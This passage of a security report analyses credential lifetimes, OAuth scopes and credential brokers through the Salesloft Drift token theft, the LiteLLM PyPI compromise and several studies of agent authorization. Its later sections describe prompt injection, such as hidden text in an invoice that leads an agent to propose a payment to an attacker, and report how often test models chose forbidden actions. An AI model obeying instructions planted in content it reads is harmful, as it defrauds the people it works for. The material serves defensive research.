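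The stolen credential therefore worked for at least four and a half days. CyberScoop reports that Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July, but its token was still active in August. According to Trend Micro, the attacker also breached SpyCloud, which was no longer a Salesloft customer.

The credential also allowed much more than a chatbot seems to need. According to SlashID, a security vendor, Drift mainly uses Salesforce to create and update sales leads and contacts and to record chats and meetings. In Cloudflare's account, the credential also let its holder list every type of record and export years of support correspondence in bulk.

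### What a shorter lifetime would have changed

Suppose Drift's access tokens had lasted 15 minutes and the attacker couldn't renew them. One fresh token would still have been enough to steal Cloudflare's data if the attacker had skipped the reconnaissance, because the last visit to Cloudflare's account took just over four minutes from login to clean-up. But the real campaign lasted ten days and hit hundreds of companies. With short-lived tokens, the attacker would have had to keep returning to Drift's servers for new ones and use each within minutes of its issue. They may have been able to keep returning, because Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until September 5.

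With a working refresh token, the attacker wouldn't have needed to return to steal another access token. Shortening only the access token's lifetime would have changed very little, because the attacker could have requested a new one every 15 minutes.

Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its outside services every week. About 109 hours passed between the attacker's first login and the final export. If the day of the weekly change had nothing to do with the attack, the chance that it would have fallen in this period is

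109 / 168 ≈ 65%

Changing the secret would have stopped the export only if the attacker couldn't steal the new one too. An attacker who expected weekly changes would also have acted faster.

Expiry after disuse would have helped Zscaler more. A refresh token that expired after a week without use would have stopped working before the campaign began on August 8, unless Drift's software was still renewing it automatically.

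Short lifetimes would also have made the stolen data less valuable. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. The attacker was testing such tokens. On August 9 they tried one from an unknown source, and Cloudflare's system rejected it as invalid.

### What narrower permissions would have changed

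If Drift's credential had been unable to read support cases, the attacker could not have taken the data that Cloudflare lost. Removing that access might not have been practical if Cloudflare's chatbot needed the cases to answer visitors, but Cloudflare doesn't mention such a need.

A narrower OAuth scope might not have been available. SlashID says many applications get too many permissions because the available scopes are too coarse. In its instructions for mobile apps, Salesforce tells developers to include a single scope, `api`, for any call to its REST API.

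An administrator can set finer limits on the Salesforce user whose account the application uses. Workato's *Salesforce*, which documents a similar integration, explains that the connector has the same permissions as the user who connects it, and recommends creating a separate user for it. Cloudflare apparently had a separate user for Drift, since it disabled a "Drift user account" after the theft, but that user could read the cases.

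Narrow permissions would have helped Zscaler less. The data stolen from it included customers' names, email addresses and job titles, and Drift probably needed some of that information to keep contacts up to date.

### What sender constraint and attestation would have changed

Okta, which sells identity software, provides evidence on sender constraint. Its *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes an attempt to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account. Salesforce refused the connection because Okta allowed access only from approved network addresses. Cloudflare's attacker also connected from addresses that didn't belong to Drift, so the same setting would probably have stopped them.

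Other customers could have done this too, since Drift's traffic came from a known set of addresses. But Okta's chief security officer told CyberScoop that setting up such restrictions can take days or weeks of testing. He also described the attacker as "not persistent". A more determined attacker could have sent the requests from inside Drift's AWS account, and so from an approved address.

Okta argues that DPoP would have prevented the reuse of stolen tokens, but that depends on where Drift would have kept the private keys. The attacker could have copied keys stored in the same database as the tokens. If the keys had been in hardware that doesn't release them, the attacker would have had to sign each request from inside Drift's systems.

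Attestation alone would not have helped, because Salesforce accepted tokens it had already issued to the real Drift. It would have helped if Drift had needed to pass a new check for every renewal, because a thief with a copied refresh token would then have lost access when the current access token expired. The attacker might still have passed the check by running code inside Drift's software, but Salesloft's account doesn't show that they did this.

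### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives programs access to many AI providers through one interface. Companies can run it as a shared server, called the proxy, which holds the providers' keys and gives each user or agent a "virtual key" that works only at the proxy. Developers can also use LiteLLM as a Python library, without the proxy.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public Python package index. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, the security scanner that TeamPCP had compromised. LiteLLM's build system always used the latest version of Trivy and ran it in the same environment as the release process, where LiteLLM kept its long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables. The attackers stole these credentials and used them to upload the packages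 directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

The malware searched each machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and configuration files, then encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how one of the AI company's engineers discovered the malware. An MCP plug-in in the engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM automatically. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed.

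LiteLLM deleted or replaced its own credentials, paused new releases and brought in Mandiant. It released a clean version on March 30 from a new build system that keeps the release process separate from other jobs.

### How far the malware spread

Accounts differ on the scale of the LiteLLM compromise. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes.

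PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, because it runs the index and removed the packages itself. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* also says the packages were available for at least two hours. FutureSearch's count works out at about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 800, so most of the difference between the totals comes from the length of the period.

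Not every download produced a victim, however. One company's build system can download a package hundreds of times in a morning, and security scanners download packages to inspect them. The first malicious version also ran only when a program loaded the proxy's code, although the second ran as soon as someone installed it. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

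Many people may have installed LiteLLM without knowing it, as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM directly, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. Datadog Security Labs advises treating every credential on an affected machine as stolen.

Mercor was the first company to acknowledge a breach, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). It supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Fortune (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that some of Mercor's customers' data was exposed. The extortion group Lapsus$ claims to have taken about four terabytes. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* says it is unclear how the group got the data, so the figure is weak evidence of what the malware itself took.

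### Whether temporary publishing tokens would have prevented it

PyPI already offers publishers a token service, Trusted Publishers, which exchanges a platform assertion from the build system for a short-lived upload token. FutureSearch says this "would have prevented" the attack, because a stolen PyPI token would no longer have been enough to carry it out.

Temporary upload tokens might not have stopped the attackers, because the malicious scanner ran in the same environment as LiteLLM's release process. If that environment could request tokens, the scanner might have requested one too. The attackers would then have had to publish during the build or soon after it. That is harder than using a stored key at any time, but an automated attack could have done it. Temporary tokens would have worked much better if LiteLLM had also run the scanner separately from the release process. PyPI also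 recommends requiring a person to approve each release.

LiteLLM built its releases on CircleCI, which is not among the four platforms that PyPI lists as supporting Trusted Publishers. PyPI therefore had no platform assertion to check, and LiteLLM used long-lived keys instead. Since the attack, LiteLLM has begun moving its publishing to GitHub Actions, which PyPI supports.

### Malicious code inside an attested process

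Suppose the accounts department runs the LiteLLM proxy on a server with SPIRE. The proxy stores no keys. Instead, it presents its SVID to an STS whenever it needs a token for an AI provider. On March 24, an automatic update installs the first malicious version.

The proxy and the malware both run in Python under the same account, so SPIRE would accept both if the registration specified only the account and the program file. If the registration also included the container image's hash, SPIRE would at first refuse the updated image containing the malware. But if the company's build system registers every new image automatically, SPIRE would soon give that image a valid identity.

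The malware could then request an SVID, exchange it for tokens and repeat this for as long as it ran. FutureSearch doesn't describe any code aimed at SPIRE, but the malware did something similar on cloud servers. It queried the internal addresses from which a cloud provider gives temporary credentials to the software on a machine. These requests came from inside a legitimate workload, so the provider had no obvious reason to refuse them.

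Short lifetimes would still limit the use of tokens the malware had sent elsewhere, especially if TeamPCP was as slow to exploit them as it was after the Trivy thefts. But the LiteLLM malware also tried to install a persistent backdoor, which would let the attackers keep requesting new tokens until someone removed it.

Narrow permissions would limit the damage even while the malware was running. On Kubernetes, the malware tried to read every secret in the cluster and start a privileged program on every machine. Both attempts fail if the proxy's service account lacks those permissions, which an AI gateway does not need.

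### The risk of keeping every key in one place

The malware mostly took credentials that people had left on their own machines, which supports the case for brokers. A laptop that held only a virtual key for a gateway would have given the malware much less to steal. But a gateway that holds everyone's keys is an attractive target, as the LiteLLM theft showed a month later.

*CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, describes a bug that let attackers read the LiteLLM proxy's database. The bug was in the code that checks virtual keys, so attackers didn't need a valid key. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Sysdig, which saw attempts to exploit the bug within about 36 hours of its disclosure. According to VPNCentral's *Critical LiteLLM SQL injection flaw is already being exploited in the wild*, the attacker targeted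 the three tables that can contain virtual keys, the AI providers' credentials and the proxy's configuration.

The bug affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on a version it had checked for malware, such as 1.82.6. A company that followed this advice and didn't update again was vulnerable to the new attack. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases, except for security fixes. This policy would have covered both cases.

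Whether a broker reduces risk overall depends on how much better its protection is. Suppose ten agents each hold one key, and each key has a 5% chance of leaking in a year. A broker that holds all ten has a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes them all:

| | Keys lost per year, on average | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent holds its own key | 10 × 5% = 0.5 | Almost zero if the leaks are independent |
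| The broker holds all ten | 10 × 1% = 0.1 | 1% |

The broker cuts the average loss by 80% but makes a total loss much more likely. A company that could survive losing one key but not all ten might reasonably hesitate to use it. But in practice separate keys don't leak independently. If all ten agents had installed LiteLLM on the morning of March 24, the malware could have taken every key at once.

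Drift was the same kind of store, shared by hundreds of companies. SpecterOps points out that customers had extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud, probably without realizing it. Storing the tokens together also helped the response, because Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on one day.

A broker can be built so that one break-in exposes less. Hartman's separation of policy from credential delivery would have helped against the April bug, because a flaw in the code that checks callers would not have exposed the providers' credentials. A gateway can also store fewer keys, since Anthropic and OpenAI accept short-lived tokens in place of API keys. A thief who copied the gateway's database would then find no lasting key to either service, though an attacker running code inside the gateway could still request tokens for both.

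## Hijacked agents with valid tokens: tests of credential brokers

An attacker who wants the accounts department's money can hide instructions in an invoice for the invoice agent to carry out, without stealing a token or breaking into a broker. Attestation, the STS and DPoP don't detect this attack because the program and its token are both genuine.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization. The invoice folder is like the inbox they describe, which an agent needs permission to read but which also contains text from strangers.

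Suppose the agent's tokens let it read that folder and propose payments. The damage then depends on what the hidden text tells it to do:

| Hidden instruction | Do the tokens permit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the personnel folder | no | The storage service refuses |
| Approve a payment | no | The payment system refuses |
| Propose €4,200 to the attacker's account | yes | The clerk sees an ordinary proposal |
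| Propose a genuine payment twice | yes | The company may pay twice |
| Copy a competitor's prices into a payment reference | yes | The attacker sees them if the clerk approves the payment |

Downscoping keeps the agent out of the personnel folder and stops it from approving payments, but the other three requests are within its permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to OAuth scopes, which can permit transfers but can't limit them to "$100 to Bob". Finer scopes don't solve the problem, because there are too many possible amounts and recipients, and the right value may depend on something the agent only learns during the task.

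### The same hijacked request with four kinds of authorization

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much narrow permissions achieve against hijacked agents. The experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and five small open models. In each scenario, the model fetched some content with an attacker's instructions in it and then chose its next action. The test software saved that request and replayed it under four conditions, resetting the data each time:

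- a broad bearer token
- a token that listed the permitted actions and resources
- the same narrow permissions with DPoP
- the same narrow permissions, checked by a separate policy engine

Because every condition received an identical request, differences in the outcome couldn't come from the model behaving better in one run than another.

The models made 6,393 decisions after seeing the planted text and chose a forbidden action in 2,054 of them. With the broad token, 1,649 of these actions succeeded, and the rest failed for other reasons. None succeeded with narrow permissions. DPoP and the policy engine made no further difference, which makes sense because nobody had stolen a token. The protection came from checking each request against the token's permissions, so it would work equally well for an unattested agent.

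Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a working permission check should produce a result of zero. The experiment is more useful for showing how often the check was needed, which was in 9% to 38% of decisions, depending on the model. The models had three to eight billion parameters, and stronger ones may be harder to hijack.

In an earlier pilot, a narrow token let an agent make the same legitimate payment twice. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a token that could limit this by specifying a maximum number of calls as well as an action, a resource and an expiry time. If twelve invoices arrived, the agent could get a token for twelve payment proposals. A hijacked agent could still replace a genuine proposal with a fraudulent one, but it couldn't add hundreds more.

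### The broker in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested a complete broker. They assume that the attacker controls everything the language model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed what the user delegated. They derive eight requirements from this:

| Requirement | What it means for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every token leads back to the clerk |
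| Narrowing at each handover | The supplier checker can't get more access than the invoice agent |
| Binding to a workload identity | A thief can't use the token from another program |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens soon expire |
| Automatic key rotation | A stolen key stops working |
| Revocation that spreads | Cancelling a token also cancels those derived from it |
| Tamper-evident log | An investigator can trace each action to a delegation |
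| Decisions outside the model | Ordinary software decides whether to allow a request |

They consider the last requirement the most important, because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it.

They then checked three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the MCP authorization specification. By default, the frameworks met none of the eight requirements. MCP fully met the requirement for short lifetimes and partly met five others. The researchers ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent, and otherwise relied on code and documentation. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the result mainly shows how much developers have to add themselves.

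The paper also compares nine standards and similar building blocks, including OAuth token exchange, SPIFFE and DPoP. None of them meets every requirement alone, so the broker combines several. With the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The clerk logs in, and the broker issues a token for the task, bound to the invoice agent's workload identity.
2. If the invoice agent hands work to the supplier checker, the broker exchanges the token for a narrower, short-lived one bound to the supplier checker.
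3. Each tool call goes to the broker, which verifies the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, who is presenting it and what it permits.
4. The broker records the decision and the chain of delegation.

The researchers wrote this in about 160 lines of Python and compared it with a default setup in which every agent shares one broad bearer token and the model decides what to do. The results were:

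| Test | Default setup | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four threats: confused deputy, stolen token, request for extra permissions, compromised sub-agent | All four succeeded | All four failed |
| 11 attacks on the broker's design | Not applicable | All failed |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | Not applicable | None accepted |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
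| Time per decision | Not reported | 2.6 microseconds |

A random token almost never has a valid signature, so the 200,000 rejections mainly show that the checking code has no obvious bug. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio of 8,100 to 1.5 depends on their choices, since they chose the first figure and the second is the average size of the tasks they delegated. The more general result is that a compromised sub-agent's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow with the company's systems.

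The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies also needs a qualification. The paper defines this threat as misuse of authority that the agent has, but the broker checks only whether the token permits an action. The misuse it blocked must therefore have been outside the token's permissions, and it would have allowed a proposal to pay the attacker's account.

### What survives without an attested identity

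Dantuluri and Sundi tested one attack that they expected to succeed. If the attacker presents both a stolen token and the victim's SVID, the broker accepts the request. They conclude that binding a token to a workload is only as strong as the attestation behind the workload's identity.

The broker uses only Python's standard library, so the test software probably supplied the identities itself instead of getting them from SPIRE. The researchers didn't repeat their tests with weaker identities, but the design shows what would probably happen. Suppose each agent authenticates to the broker with a client secret, and the attacker has copied the relevant one:

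| Attack | Result with a copied client secret | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent act outside its permissions | Still fails | The broker compares the action with the token |
| Request extra permissions | Still fails | An exchange can only narrow a token |
| Forge or alter a token | Still fails | The attacker lacks the broker's signing key |
| Use an expired or revoked token | Still fails | The broker checks the time and its revocation records |
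| Use a stolen token | Succeeds | The secret makes the thief look like the token's holder |
| Delegate a stolen token to another agent | Succeeds | The broker lets the apparent holder delegate it |
| Use a compromised sub-agent to reach more systems | Depends on which credentials it can copy | Another agent's token and secret give it that agent's access |

On this reading, nine of the 11 attacks on the broker's design would still fail. The exceptions are replaying a stolen token unchanged and delegating another agent's token. As with token exchange, the log would record the victim's identity instead of the thief's.

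The compromised sub-agent may be the biggest practical problem. If the supplier checker runs under the same account as the invoice agent, it may be able to read the invoice agent's secret and token and use them to propose payments, even if its own token only lets it compare bank details. An operator without attestation can reduce this risk by running the two agents on separate machines.

### A credential for one approved action

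The design in *Sovereign Execution Broker* limits an agent to one exact action, including details that an ordinary token leaves open. It is meant for changes to cloud systems, such as opening port 443 in a firewall to a particular range of addresses. A separate service approves the change and signs a certificate describing it. Before acting on the certificate, the broker checks that:

- the signature is valid and the request matches the certificate exactly
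- the certificate hasn't expired and nobody has revoked it
- the company's policy hasn't changed since the approval
- the firewall hasn't changed since the approval, beyond a set tolerance
- nobody has used the certificate before

The broker gets a temporary credential from AWS or Kubernetes only after that. An AWS session policy can restrict the credential to one firewall but may not be able to specify the port, so the broker sends the request through its own proxy, which checks the port as well.

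The same approach could help with payments. A hijacked agent with a general payment token can change the amount or recipient, or repeat the payment. A certificate that permits only a single payment of €4,200 to a specified account would prevent all three.

The researchers tested the broker against nine kinds of attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and no unauthorized change got through. The cases included altered requests, reused certificates and a loss of contact with the revocation service. The researchers simulated the network failures and database crashes, but measured speed on live AWS and Kubernetes systems. The broker typically added 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change. The paper's conclusion gives the AWS figure as 195 milliseconds, which doesn't match the paper's measurements.

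The AWS figure is about 50,000 times the decision time that Dantuluri and Sundi report. Their test ran on a laptop and didn't include getting credentials from a cloud provider, so it is weak evidence of the delay in a real deployment. But even 137 milliseconds is short for an occasional firewall change or payment.

Strict checks also block some legitimate work. When the broker allowed no changes since approval, it rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated busy system. The simulation's background changes included edits to descriptions and labels, which would often be harmless.

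The design works only if the agent has no other way to make changes, so the company has to configure its cloud to refuse requests that bypass the broker. The broker also doesn't check whether an approved action is sensible, so if the approval service accepts a bank account number from a fraudulent invoice, the broker will allow the payment to that account.

### Checking each call outside the agent's machine

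*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine, where the agent can't change the gateway's rules. The user's software signs each message with the user's own key. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the permissions of the user who signed it. If an invoice contains the words "the finance director has approved this", the agent gains no extra permissions, because the director didn't sign the message.

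The gateway also checks the details of each call, such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, which a downscoped token usually doesn't restrict. It also limits how often the agent can use each tool. The gateway can hold the services' credentials and add them to a request only after approving it.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks based on a study of deployed agents. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway, no attack succeeded. However, the caller's identity in the test didn't have permission to use the dangerous tools, so the rules were certain to block the attacks.

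A second test, closer to the invoice agent's situation, used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. In these tasks, the hijacked agent acts with the real user's authority, and Kodathala acknowledges that verifying the user doesn't help here. The gateway still blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, mainly through a list of known payees.

The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 100% to 80%. Neither of the two models tested had completed an attack without the gateway, so on this benchmark the gateway made the agents less useful without reducing the number of successful attacks. A company with weaker models or more at stake might still find the gateway worthwhile.

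An agent with other tools can also bypass the gateway. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. Keeping the services' credentials on the gateway makes this less dangerous, because the built-in tools then have no keys to use.

### How strong the evidence is

The three broker designs have only been tested by their own designers:

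| Test | Language models | Services | Who set the permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagverdiyev | Five small models | Simulated | The researcher |
| Dantuluri and Sundi | None | Simulated | The researchers |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | None in the reported tests | Live AWS and Kubernetes, with some simulated faults | The researchers, through prepared certificates |
| Kodathala | 15 models in the main test | Mostly simulated | The researcher |

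Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. Kodathala has released the gateway and the experiments, so others can check them. But Kodathala compared the gateway with simplified versions of two rival designs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the originals.

The attack sets are a bigger limitation. The researchers chose the cases in advance, and most of them tested a rule that the broker was built to enforce. A real attacker would learn what the agent is allowed to do and look for a harmful use of it. Zero successes in 1,000 test cases would imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 0.3% only if the cases were a random sample of real attacks.

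These tests are therefore good evidence that brokers can enforce fixed limits, but only weak evidence of how much fraud a company would still suffer. Combinations of permitted actions are especially hard to control, and Surapani and colleagues list limiting them among the main unsolved problems.

### Choosing permissions before the task is known

The tests also start with suitable permissions, which companies often fail to set even for predictable software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. An agent is harder to limit because it chooses its steps as it works. If the clerk asks it to sort out the morning's bills, it may find halfway through that it needs an archived invoice to settle a dispute.

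Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software can predict the necessary permissions from a description of the task. The dataset contained 600 office tasks and 15 possible permissions, and Noyan kept 100 tasks for the final test. One predictor was a small language model trained for this purpose, and the other was Claude Haiku 4.5 with a few examples:

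| | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks given a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system must deny needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and that, on average across permission types, at least 90% of the permissions it grants must be necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting, so a company using either one would have to interrupt its staff often or give agents more access than they need.

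An attacker who can influence the task description can also get the predictor to grant too many permissions. For the invoice agent, the STS should therefore set permissions from the clerk's own words, before the agent opens any invoices. If the agent later requests more permissions, the request could come from an attacker.

Training the agent to use less access hasn't solved the problem either. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that training raised the share of tasks a small model completed without excess access from 64% to 98% on the researchers' own tests. On an independent benchmark, the trained model chose unnecessarily powerful tools in 45% of cases, the same as before training. Further training on tasks modeled on that benchmark reduced this to 38%.

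Sharma and colleagues try to avoid the prediction problem by having each service work out which calls the user's task requires. Suppose a user signs the request "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase then expects a payment to Citi of

*amount* = *balance* / 4

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101. This controls the amount and recipient without anyone creating a special permission for them.

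In tests with 100 tasks, the system asked the user to approve each of the 634 calls that didn't fit the task. With their original wording, 71 tasks ran without extra questions. The other 29 needed approval because the request was vague or relied on information stored elsewhere, such as in a file. After the researchers rewrote the unclear tasks, all 100 ran without extra questions.

The invoice agent's work resembles those 29 tasks, because the amount and the bank account are in the invoice. The payment system would have to ask the clerk about every payment, which encourages the clerk to approve by habit. The company could make each question easier by having the clerk name the supplier in the task and having its supplier database sign the bank account number. The clerk would then have to check only the amount.
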